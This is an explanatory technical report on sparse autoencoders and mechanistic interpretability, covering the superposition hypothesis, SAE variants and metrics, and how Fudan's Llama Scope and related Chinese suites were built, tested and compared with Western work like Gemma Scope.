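# Sparse autoencoders and mechanistic interpretability in Chinese labs since 2024

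## What sparse autoencoders do and how the method reached China

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and steps that produce it. Since 2023 its most used tool has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the first network's internal state as a short list of active concepts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the early large-scale work. Chinese groups began using the method in February 2024, first the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in Shanghai and later Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. In this report, "Chinese" refers mainly to mainland institutions, and Hong Kong groups are identified as such.

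A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms each token's vector separately. Each block takes its input from the residual stream, the running vector for each token, and adds its output back to it. The numbers computed at any of these stages are called activations, and the individual units inside an MLP block are called neurons.

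### Why single neurons are hard to read

Researchers usually can't explain a language model by taking neurons one at a time and seeing which texts make each of them fire. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and can infer little about what the model is doing when one of them fires.

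The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis: a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. A small example shows how this can work at all. Take three concepts (Korean text, legal language and computer code) and a vector with only two entries. Three directions in a plane cannot all stand at right angles, but they can sit 120 degrees apart:

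- Korean: (1, 0)
- legal: (−0.5, 0.87)
- code: (−0.5, −0.87)

The vector stored for a text is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each multiplied by that concept's strength. Reading a concept back means taking the dot product of the stored vector with that concept's direction (multiplying the matching entries and adding the results), then applying the ReLU function, which sets any negative result to zero.

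| Concepts present | Stored vector | Read back: Korean, legal, code |
|---|---|---|
| Korean at 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Korean at 1, legal at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Korean at 1, legal at 0.2 | (0.9, 0.17) | 0.9, 0, 0 |
| All three at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme recovers a single concept perfectly. When two strong concepts occur together, it recovers each at half strength. A weak concept next to a strong one is lost, and all three together cancel out. The scheme is therefore useful only if concepts rarely coincide. If each of the three appears independently in 1% of texts, about 1% of the texts that contain any of them contain more than one. If each appears in half of all texts, that share rises to 57%. The example also reproduces the problem with neurons, because neither entry of the vector represents a single concept. The first entry rises for Korean and falls for both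 legal language and code, while the second separates legal language from code but does not change for Korean.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes the general model as x = Wf for storage and f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b) for reading back. The vector f lists the concepts' strengths, the columns of W are their directions, and b is a learned offset. The matrix WᵀW contains all the overlaps. In this example, its diagonal entries are 1 and its other entries, which are the interference, are all −0.5.

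A network can learn this trick in training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to represent five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was inactive 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers also found triangles like the one above. They said it was very unclear what generalises to real networks.

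Real networks have far more room than a plane, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) placed 32,768 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions and found that the closest pair had a cosine similarity of only 0.09, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. Small overlaps still add up when many concepts are active together, which is why the ReLU matters. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a purely linear read-out that works for every combination of active concepts needs a width that grows nearly as the square of the number of active concepts.

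Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give an example without superposition, in which a single neuron is either on or off and four mutually exclusive concepts each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that responds to two concepts. The researchers had tried to train models to have sparse activations and readable neurons from the start, but this argument and their experiments persuaded them to analyse already trained models instead.

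### The autoencoder and its variants

An SAE has to undo the storage step without knowing the directions in advance. It takes an activation vector x, recorded while the model processes ordinary text, and jointly learns which directions to use, which of them are active, and how strongly.

- Encoder: f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
- Decoder: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec
- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_F)

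The encoder computes a strength for each of F features, and the decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions (the columns of W_dec), weighted by these strengths. A feature is one entry in this learned dictionary and ideally stands for one concept. Some papers call the entry a "latent" to distinguish it from whatever concept the model actually uses. F is the SAE's width, and F divided by the length of x is the expansion factor. For example, 32,768 features for a vector of 4,096 numbers is an expansion factor of 8.

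The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the total strength of the active features multiplied by λ. Without such a penalty, the choice of strengths would be arbitrary. In the three-concept example, the directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the vector unchanged, and infinitely many combinations of strengths produce the same vector. The penalty favors the combination with the smallest total strength.

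The L1 penalty also distorts feature strengths, because it depends on how strong a feature is and not just on whether it is active. Suppose one feature is active with true strength a. The SAE then minimises (a − f)² + λf, and the minimum lies at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out at 0.9. This shrinkage makes every reconstruction slightly wrong in the same direction. An SAE can also lower the penalty without changing its output, by shrinking all its strengths and lengthening its decoder columns to match. Researchers prevent this by fixing the columns at length one or by including their length in the penalty.

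Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty. Their Top-k SAE keeps the k largest feature strengths on each token and sets the others to zero, so the main loss contains only reconstruction error. This removes the shrinkage that the penalty caused and lets the researcher choose the number of active features directly instead of tuning λ by trial and error. Top-k's weakness is that it keeps the same number of features on every token, however much information the token carries, and a feature can be set to zero merely because others were stronger.

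The JumpReLU variant replaces the fixed number of active features with a learned threshold θ for each feature. Scores above θ pass through unchanged, and scores below it become zero. For example, an encoder might give three features raw scores of 2.0, 0.9 and 0.3 on one token and 2.0, 0.3 and 0.2 on the next, where anything under 0.5 is noise. A plain ReLU lets all the noise through. Lowering the encoder's offset by 0.5 removes the noise but also cuts the real 2.0 to 1.5. Top-k with k = 2 keeps the correct scores on the first token but also keeps a noisy 0.3 on the second. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 removes the noise from both tokens and leaves the real scores unchanged.

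The threshold is hard to train. A tiny change in θ usually alters nothing, since no score lies exactly there, so ordinary gradient methods get no signal. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) noticed that the loss averaged over many tokens does change smoothly with θ. They estimated its slope from the scores that fall in a narrow window around the threshold. Raising θ switches off a few borderline features, which lowers the penalty by λ for each one but makes the reconstruction somewhat less accurate, and training settles where the two effects balance. The penalty counts active features and ignores their size, so it causes no shrinkage. On activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs matched Top-k's reconstructions at equal sparsity and often slightly beat them, without needing Top-k's sorting step. Features from the two types scored about equally in manual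 and automated ratings of interpretability.

### How researchers measure an SAE

L0 is the average number of features active per token. A low L0 makes explanations shorter, but an SAE can achieve it by reconstructing activations poorly, so papers also report a measure of the damage, usually Delta LM loss. This is the rise in the model's prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. If the loss rises from 2.00 to 2.10, Delta LM loss is 0.10.

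Small differences in these numbers can reflect large differences in model quality. Gao and colleagues put their largest SAE's reconstructions into GPT-4 and compared the damage with that of deleting the activation. The SAE scored 98.2% on this scale, but they found that a model with the resulting loss would have needed only 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The 98.2% score is high partly because deleting the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction does well by comparison. L0 and reconstruction error can also both be optimized without explaining anything, since an infinitely wide SAE could give every vector its own feature. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) state in *Gemma Scope* that the field has no agreed measure of SAE quality, so any ranking of SAE suites, Chinese or Western, is tentative.

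A dead feature almost never activates, so it adds little to the dictionary. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die. They reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and training dead features to predict the remaining error. They count a feature as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. The Fudan team's guideline for Llama Scope uses a window of 100,000 tokens, so the two groups' percentages are not directly comparable.

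Since nobody can label millions of features by hand, labs automate the work by giving a language model the texts that activate a feature most and having it write a description or a score. Labs also check features by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model being studied runs. If a feature represents a certain bridge, adding its direction should make the model mention the bridge.

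### Transcoders, crosscoders and circuits

An SAE describes a model's state at one point, whereas a transcoder is a sparse dictionary that predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, so it can stand in for the block. If a block responds to "Eiffel Tower" by writing "Paris" into the residual stream, a good transcoder might show this as a single feature that detects "Eiffel Tower" and writes "Paris". Two research groups arrived at the idea at nearly the same time. The Llama Scope paper cites a May 2024 paper by Xuyang Ge and colleagues on the Fudan team and a June 2024 paper by Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda.

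Another limitation is that separately trained SAEs each learn their own dictionary, so entry 512 in one is unrelated to entry 512 in another. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) points out that this rules out direct comparison between stages of a model's training. A crosscoder is a single sparse dictionary trained jointly on several layers, models or training snapshots. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), a note they called preliminary. Each feature has one strength shared across snapshots and a separate decoder direction for each snapshot. If the decoder direction of a feature for legal language has almost zero length in an early snapshot and is long in a later one, the model acquired the feature between the two.

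A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together produce a given behaviour. A very small circuit in a model that writes code might consist of one feature that tracks whether a bracket is still open and a second feature, activated by the first, that raises the probability of a closing bracket. To find larger circuits, researchers often build a replacement model, a copy of the model in which sparse substitutes such as transcoders replace some blocks. They can then draw an attribution graph for one prompt, which shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the graph might show arrows from a "France" feature and a "capital city" feature to the output "Paris", with a number on each arrow. The graph applies only to that prompt, so researchers have to test separately whether the same circuit works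 on others.

### History: the Western starting points

In Anthropic's 2023 paper on dictionary learning, *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer model and concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) showed that the method could scale to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, using SAEs of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and one responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, though 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead. Within weeks, OpenAI followed with a 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4. Both companies had trained these SAEs on closed models, at a single depth in each. Google DeepMind then released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs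 covering every layer of two open models and selected layers of a third. Lieberum and colleagues report that this took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), Gemma Scope 2 extended the coverage in 2025 to the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

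### From neuron studies to Qwen-Scope

Chinese researchers already had work on individual neurons to build on in 2024. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, by Damai Dai, Li Dong and colleagues (2022), examined how MLP neurons represent knowledge, and Tang and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons behind a model's multilingual abilities. Both papers have authors from Chinese universities. They studied single neurons, which are hard to interpret when they are polysemantic, but their questions also apply to SAE features. The Llama Scope paper lists both among the neuron studies whose insights could apply to those features.

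The SAE method reached China through published papers. He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained dictionaries on a model that plays the board game Othello, four months after Anthropic's one-layer study and at a similarly small scale. Eight months later, Llama Scope used the Top-k training method from OpenAI's June 2024 paper, then converted the trained SAEs to the thresholded form that DeepMind had described in July. Fudan researchers were thus using Western methods within months, at least when the Western labs had written them up in full.

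The Chinese suites differ considerably in what they cover. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists Llama Scope and both Gemma Scope suites as covering the residual stream, attention output, MLP output and transcoders. Qwen-Scope covers only the residual stream, but it spans many more models than Llama Scope, which covers one. Llama Scope is the only one of the four suites whose training text is public. Between the releases of Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope, the Fudan team worked on tracing circuits through attention layers and built its own sparse replacement for an attention layer.

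The timeline sets the Chinese releases among the Western ones they drew on or ran alongside.

- **February 2024, Fudan:** He and colleagues trace circuits through dictionary features in Othello-GPT.
- **May 2024, Fudan:** Ge and colleagues publish a method for finding circuits with linear computation graphs.
- **May 2024, Anthropic:** Templeton and colleagues scale SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet.
- **June 2024, OpenAI:** Gao and colleagues publish Top-k SAEs for GPT-4.
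- **July 2024, Google DeepMind:** Rajamanoharan and colleagues publish JumpReLU SAEs.
- **August 2024, Google DeepMind:** Lieberum and colleagues release Gemma Scope.
- **October 2024, Fudan:** He and colleagues release Llama Scope, 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B.
- **October 2024, Anthropic:** Lindsey and colleagues introduce crosscoders.
- **2025, Google:** Gemma Scope 2 covers the Gemma 3 family.
- **May 2026, Alibaba:** *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes 14 groups of SAEs on seven Qwen models.

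## How Fudan built and tested Llama Scope

Llama Scope covers a single open model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Base, which is the version before any chat training. It covers far more places in that model than the early Western projects did in theirs. OpenMOSS introduced the suite on 29 October 2024, according to the change log of the team's code library, *Language Model SAEs*. The weights carry an Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can use and modify them.

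### What the suite contains

The 256 SAEs come from 32 layers, four positions per layer and two widths. Three of the positions are the residual stream after the layer's MLP block, the attention block's output and the MLP block's output. At the fourth, the team trained a transcoder instead of an ordinary SAE. Every position has one dictionary of 32,768 features and one of 131,072, which are 8 and 32 times the 4,096 numbers in Llama's activation vector. The dictionaries have about 21 million features in total. Their encoders and decoders hold roughly 172 billion weights, more than twenty times as many as Llama itself. He and colleagues use the name L15R-8x for the narrow SAE on the residual stream at layer 15 (the sixteenth layer, since the count starts at zero).

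He and colleagues set their suite beside three Western ones:

| | Llama Scope | Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs | GPT-4 SAEs | Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1 8B, open | Closed | Closed | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, open |
| Training text | SlimPajama, public | Proprietary | Proprietary | Proprietary |
| Layers | Every layer | Middle layer | One late layer, 5/6 of the way up | Every layer |
| Positions | All four | Residual stream | Residual stream | All four |
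| Features per SAE | 32K, 128K | 1M, 4M, 34M | 128K, 1M, 16M | 16K, 64K, 128K; 256K to 1M in places |
| Expansion factor | 8, 32 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 4.6, 7.1, 28.5, 36.6 |
| Activation function | Top-k | ReLU | Top-k | JumpReLU |

Gemma Scope is the project most similar to Llama Scope. The table slightly understates its coverage because it leaves out a third, larger Gemma model, which DeepMind covered in part. Anthropic's largest dictionary has about 260 times as many features as Llama Scope's largest, but it covers only one layer of a model that outsiders can't run. Tracing a computation through a model requires a dictionary at each layer, which Llama Scope provides. A larger dictionary is better for finding rare concepts, because 131,072 features are probably too few to represent every concept in an 8-billion-parameter model separately.

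### How the team trained it

The team trained the autoencoders on SlimPajama, a public web corpus of 627 billion tokens, split into passages of 1,024 tokens. They generated Llama's activations during training instead of storing them.

Activation vectors differ greatly in length between layers, and a learning rate that works for short vectors can be much too high for long ones. The team therefore normalised the inputs to a standard size so that similar training settings could work across the suite.

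Llama Scope uses OpenAI's Top-k SAE but changes how it selects the k features. A feature's effect on the reconstruction is its strength multiplied by the length of its decoder column. Ordinary Top-k ranks features by strength alone, which matches their effects only if all columns have the same length. Suppose feature A has strength 2.0 and a column of length 0.5, and feature B has strength 1.5 and a column of length 1. Ordinary Top-k ranks A above B, although A adds a vector of length 1.0 and B adds one of length 1.5. Llama Scope ranks B higher because it uses the product, fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, where fᵢ is the feature's strength and dᵢ is its decoder column. Column lengths can then vary freely during training without distorting the selection.

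They also lowered K gradually, from 4,096 (the number of dimensions in the activation vector) to 50 over the first 10% of training steps. In a Top-k SAE, only the K features selected on a token contribute to the reconstruction and are trained on its error. If K were 50 from the start, a narrow SAE would train 0.15% of its features on each token, and some features might never be selected and so never improve. At 4,096 the share is 12.5%, so nearly every feature gets some training before K falls. In the wide SAEs, the share falls from about 3% to 0.04%.

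After training, the team replaced the ranking with a JumpReLU threshold, which made fifty the average number of active features instead of a fixed count. With a threshold, checking whether a feature is active requires only that feature's own score, whereas Top-k requires computing all the others too. The switch explains why the comparison above lists Llama Scope as Top-k, while Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, lists the architecture of the layer 4 SAE as JumpReLU.

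### What the team's tests found

He and colleagues report that their recipe cut L0 from about 150 to about 50 while reconstructing activations as well as before or better. If that holds, describing what is active on a token takes a third as many features, with no loss of accuracy. It is much less clear how much of the gain comes from the team's own changes. They measured those changes against their replication of the ordinary Top-k SAE, which they suspect has a bug, and a faulty baseline makes almost any modification look good. Rerunning the comparison with OpenAI's own implementation as the baseline would settle the question.

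Another problem is the "explained variance" score. The usual formula is

1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. The Llama Scope paper divides by ‖x‖² instead, which also counts the part of the activation that is the same on every token. Say the squared length averages 100, of which 60 comes from the constant part and 40 from real variation. An SAE with a squared error of 20 then scores 80% on the paper's formula and 50% on the usual one. Worse, a useless SAE that outputs the average vector for every token would score 60% instead of zero. Comparisons between two Llama Scope SAEs at the same layer and position still work, since both share a denominator. Comparisons with other suites don't, and comparisons between layers are doubtful, because the constant part may be larger in some layers than in others.

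The team also tested whether the SAEs work outside their training conditions, as most users will need them to. The first test used texts longer than the 1,024-token training passages, which matters most to people who study long documents or long chains of reasoning.

The second check applied an SAE trained only on the base model to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version. At layer 15, Delta LM loss was 0.162 on the base model and 0.090 on the instruct model. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, this means that swapping in the SAE's reconstruction lowered the probability of the correct next token by about 15% on average in the base model and about 9% in the instruct model. Delta LM loss is measured from each model's own starting loss, so the lower figure doesn't show that the SAE fits the instruct model better. But the SAE clearly still worked on the new model, which suggests that fine-tuning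 left most of the base model's directions at this layer in place. If other layers behave like layer 15, researchers can reuse a base-model SAE instead of training a new one.

To test interpretability, the team had GPT-4o score 768 features and found on a manual check that about 10% were uninterpretable. This is encouraging, but the sample covers only about one in 27,000 of the suite's features. The labels are also based only on the texts where a feature fires most strongly, which is where features tend to look most interpretable. If a feature's twenty strongest texts all discussed earthquakes, for example, GPT-4o would label it "earthquakes" and a human checker would agree, even if the feature also fired at a third of that strength on anything involving damage to buildings. The 10% therefore looks like a lower bound on the share of features with a wrong or incomplete label. A fairer test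 would draw texts from the whole range of strengths, or have a model use the label to predict where the feature will fire in other texts.

### Whether a wider dictionary finds new features

Widening a dictionary could simply cut the same concepts into finer pieces, which researchers call feature splitting. It could also add concepts that the narrower dictionary missed. To tell these apart, one has to decide when a feature in one SAE has a near relative in another, and the natural measure is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. Any two directions have some similarity by chance, so the team needed a cutoff. For F features in D dimensions they used

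ε = √(12 ln F / D)

For the narrow SAEs, F is 32,768 and D is 4,096, so √(12 ln F / D) is about 0.17.

Two random directions exceed a similarity of ε with probability at most exp(−Dε²/2), a standard bound that simplifies to F⁻⁶ for this choice of ε. A dictionary of F features contains about F²/2 pairs, so the chance that even one random pair passes the cutoff is below F⁻⁴/2, or less than one in a billion billion. This is consistent with the team's simulation, in which the most similar random pair reached only 0.09. Two features that pass the cutoff are therefore almost certainly related by something the SAE learned.

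Two features that meet the cutoff may still mean quite different things, because a similarity of 0.174 corresponds to an angle of 80 degrees, which is not far from perpendicular. The cutoff is therefore useful for finding features unrelated to any other, but meeting it is weak evidence that two features represent the same concept.

He and colleagues conclude that feature splitting reveals new features, citing a Brexit feature that appears in the wider SAE but has no counterpart in the narrow one. The example shows that this can happen, but not how often. Alternatively, the narrow SAE may handle a text about Brexit by combining its features for Britain, the European Union and referendums. The wide SAE would then have found a shorter description of something the narrow SAE could already express. One could distinguish these explanations by deleting the Brexit direction from the activations and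 checking whether the narrow SAE's reconstruction gets worse.

### Dead features in the attention SAEs

The attention-output SAEs are the weakest part of the suite. In the current model card, He and colleagues mark the 32 wide ones "Not recommended" because so many of their features are inactive. They say that they and other researchers had seen the same problem in GPT-2 Small, but they were not certain of the cause. An earlier version of the card lists these SAEs without the warning, so the team probably added it after the release.

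In August 2025, members of the same team returned to the problem in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025). They re-evaluated the suite's SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, and found the dead features concentrated in every attention-output layer and the last two MLP-output layers. Activations in these layers also use the fewest dimensions.

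Wang and colleagues used effective rank to measure how many dimensions a set of activations occupies. A singular value decomposition finds the main directions along which the activations vary and gives each a size. Dividing each size by their total gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and the effective rank is exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ). Four directions with equal shares have an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 70% and the other three have 10% each, it is about 2.6. In the models they examined, the effective rank was around 60% of the full dimension for attention outputs and around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

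The gap was even wider in a test on the model's predictions. The researchers deleted the attention output at Llama's middle layer and restored it one direction at a time, starting with the largest. Restoring 39.1% of the directions recovered 99% of the lost performance. Recovering the same share took 95.3% of the directions for MLP outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream. The matrix that merges the attention heads' results before they enter the residual stream causes much of the collapse, because it shrinks some directions almost to nothing.

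This could produce dead features because an SAE starts with random directions, spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions. If the data occupy only part of that space, some features will point mostly into the empty part, score low on every token, never be among the top k and so never learn. Wang and colleagues propose projecting the initial features onto the part of the space that the data occupy, a method they call Active Subspace Initialization. With 32,768 features, it nearly eliminated dead features and reconstructed activations slightly better than OpenAI's remedy, an extra loss term for dead features.

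The method alone was not enough for very large dictionaries. With a million features on Llama's middle-layer attention output, it reconstructed activations better than OpenAI's remedy but left more features dead. The researchers added SparseAdam, an optimiser that leaves a feature's settings unchanged on steps where the feature gets no training signal. In new million-feature SAEs, separate from Llama Scope's, the combination cut the share of dead features from 87% to below 1%.

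Wang and colleagues call the low rank "a key cause" of dead features in their conclusion, but elsewhere they say the causal mechanism is unresolved. The second statement fits their evidence better, though the success of the fix makes a causal link fairly likely. They also point out that Gemma Scope trained its attention SAEs one step earlier, on the heads' outputs before the merging matrix. The two suites' attention SAEs therefore describe different vectors, although the comparison table seems to show a match.

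### Llama Scope R1

In February 2025 the team released a second, smaller suite for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning text written by its large R1 model. Neuronpedia's *Llama Scope R1* page describes SAEs on the residual stream with 32,768 features each. The repository, OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill*, contains three versions, each trained on 800 million tokens:

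- SlimPajama only
- half SlimPajama and half OpenR1-Math-220k, a collection of mathematical reasoning
- OpenR1-Math-220k only

The repository is 103 GB, the size of 96 such SAEs stored at four bytes per number, which suggests that it holds one for each of the 32 layers in each version.

These SAEs differ only in their training text, with the model and width held fixed, so researchers could use them to test which features appear only in SAEs trained on reasoning text and whether general web text is enough to find them. But the release includes almost nothing beyond the weights. The repository's README is 31 bytes, and the Neuronpedia page links to the weights but not to a paper. The original suite came with long-text, Delta LM loss and interpretability results, but none have been published for this one.

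Neuronpedia publishes machine-written labels for Llama Scope's features. It labels one layer 21 feature from the mixed version "discussion of mathematical formulas and geometric concepts such as distance" and shows no score for that label. A layer 15 feature from the SlimPajama version has a label about numerical data and statistics. Readers can learn little about reasoning from either label. This may be partly because the display draws on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, about 3 million tokens in total, while a reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens. A feature that marks, say, a return to an abandoned approach would be hard to recognise from such short excerpts.

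The American interpretability company Goodfire worked on the full R1 instead. In *Under the hood of a reasoning model* (2025), Goodfire presents two SAEs, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics, and calls them the first public ones trained on "a true reasoning model". The word "true" seems to exclude distilled models like the one Fudan used. Most research groups can run Fudan's 8-billion-parameter model, but few independent researchers can run R1, so Goodfire had to upload databases of feature examples.

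### Independent tests

No one appears to have independently evaluated Llama Scope as a whole. *SAEBench* (2025), a public benchmark, reports results for Gemma Scope and for SAEs trained for the benchmark on Gemma and Pythia models, but not for Llama Scope. Its Gemma Scope scores vary substantially between layers of the same model, so the Fudan team's own results at layer 15 are a weak guide to the other 31 layers.

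The closest comparable release is Goodfire's SAE for layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the base model Fudan used. Its L0, the average number of active features per token, is 91, compared with about 50 for Llama Scope. A lower L0 is an advantage only if both SAEs reconstruct the same activations equally well. The two groups trained on different versions of the model, so these figures don't show that Llama Scope is better.

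Other outside work has tested how useful SAEs are in general. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations, under conditions where readable features ought to help, such as scarce data and wrong labels. SAE features did better on some datasets, but adding them to the ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. So a suite of SAEs can do well on reconstruction and labelling but offer little to someone who only wants a detector. The study doesn't cover circuit tracing, the use Fudan cares about most.

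The most relevant results for Llama Scope R1 come from Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model Llama Scope R1 covers, but used another group's SAE, which has 65,536 features. They picked the 100 features at layer 19 that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text, then inserted a few tokens strongly associated with each feature, such as "wait" or "but", into web text without reasoning. This significantly raised the activation of 77 of the 100 features chosen using hard mathematics problems, and 59 of the 100 chosen using a broader set of questions.

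The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples to 20 of the surviving features from each set. For each feature, Gemini wrote text that contained no reasoning but was meant to activate the feature, and paraphrased real reasoning in ways meant not to activate it. None of the 40 features passed this test, and neither did any of the 208 features tested the same way on Gemma models.

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this. In their simplified model, a reasoning activation has a strong component that never varies, such as the habit of writing "wait", and a second component spread thinly over many directions, because the same argument can take many forms. If both components have size 1, an L1 penalty of 0.2 reduces the "wait" component to 0.9. The SAE recovers at most 48% of the second component's energy (its squared length) if it is spread over 100 directions, 5%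 over 400, and 0.3% over 900. Llama Scope has no L1 penalty, but the researchers prove a similar result for Top-k. Intuitively, 50 active features per token can easily include one strong cue but not all 400 faint components.

The test is harsh. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find failures, and many features with simpler labels would probably fail it too. Ma and colleagues also say that reasoning may be spread over many features, which their method would miss. Still, the first step takes only around one hour on a single A100 for each configuration. Running it on the three versions of Llama Scope R1 would show whether training on mathematical reasoning produces features that respond to more than the vocabulary of reasoning.

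## How Fudan traces circuits through attention

Llama Scope lists the features present at each layer of a model, but tracing a circuit also requires knowing how features in one layer activate features in later ones. Transcoders make this manageable for MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Attention layers are harder because they combine information from many tokens, using dozens of heads in parallel. The OpenMOSS team has worked on this problem since February 2024 and developed its most original methods in the process.

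An attention head performs two computations at every token. Its QK circuit (for "query" and "key") determines which tokens the head draws on. The head computes a query from the current token's vector and a key from the vector of each token up to that point, takes the dot product of the query with each key, and applies the softmax function, which turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight. The OV circuit ("output" and "value") determines what the head copies from there. If A_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j, the head adds this vector to the residual stream at token i:

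out_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

W_V compresses x_j, from 4,096 numbers to 128 in Llama-3.1-8B, and W_O expands it again. An induction head uses both circuits to continue repeated phrases. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", the QK circuit matches the second "Harry" with "Potter", the token that followed the first "Harry", and the OV circuit copies "Potter" forward as a prediction.

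### Tracing features in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters and an activation vector of 128 numbers. It learns to play legal moves in the board game Othello, though not good ones. Its only input is the list of squares played so far, so it must compute which pieces have changed colour. Earlier researchers had used probes to find much of this board information in its activations, so He and colleagues at Fudan could compare their results with those findings. They report that their dictionaries recovered every type of feature known from probing, without labels. Some early-layer features represent the latest move, such as "a-4, flipping the piece above". Features in the middle layers describe the state of the board.

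At the time, researchers usually found circuits by activation patching. They ran the model on two inputs, copied one component's activation from the first run into the second, and watched how the output changed. He et al. list three problems with this method. The patched model is in a state it would never reach by itself, so its behaviour may be misleading. Later components may compensate and hide the importance of the patched one (the "hydra effect"). The number of tests grows with the square of the number of components, because each possible connection must be tested separately. With 1,000 active features, that means about 500,000 tests.

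Their alternative is to calculate the contributions directly. Once the attention weights are known, the rest of an attention head is just multiplication and addition, so its output splits exactly into one part for each input. Suppose a lower-level feature k is active at token j with strength w_k and direction d_k. Its contribution through head h to the score of a feature Y at token i is

A_ij × w_k × (e_Y · W_O W_V d_k)

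where e_Y is the row of the encoder that detects Y. For example, if the head gives token j a weight of 0.8, the feature has strength 2, and the last factor is 0.5, the contribution is 0.8. Adding up the contributions from all features, tokens and heads gives Y's score before the ReLU, apart from constant offsets and whatever the dictionaries failed to reconstruct.

Because of this calculation, He and colleagues placed their dictionaries on the token embeddings, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. These add up to the residual stream, so the features in them add up too. Separate dictionaries on the residual stream at each layer would represent a block's input and output with different features, so researchers could not subtract one from the other to see what the block had added.

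They split the attention scores in a similar way. A score is the product of a query and a key, and each of these is a sum of features, so the score is a sum over pairs of features. One pair might be "the current move is at c-1" at the later token and "c-2 holds an opponent's piece" at the earlier one. The split applies to the score before the softmax, so it explains only part of the attention weight, which also depends on the other tokens' scores. A token with a score of 3 gets 95% of the attention if the only other token has a score of 0. Adding a third token with a score of 3 reduces the first token's share to 49%, although the feature pairs behind its score haven't changed.

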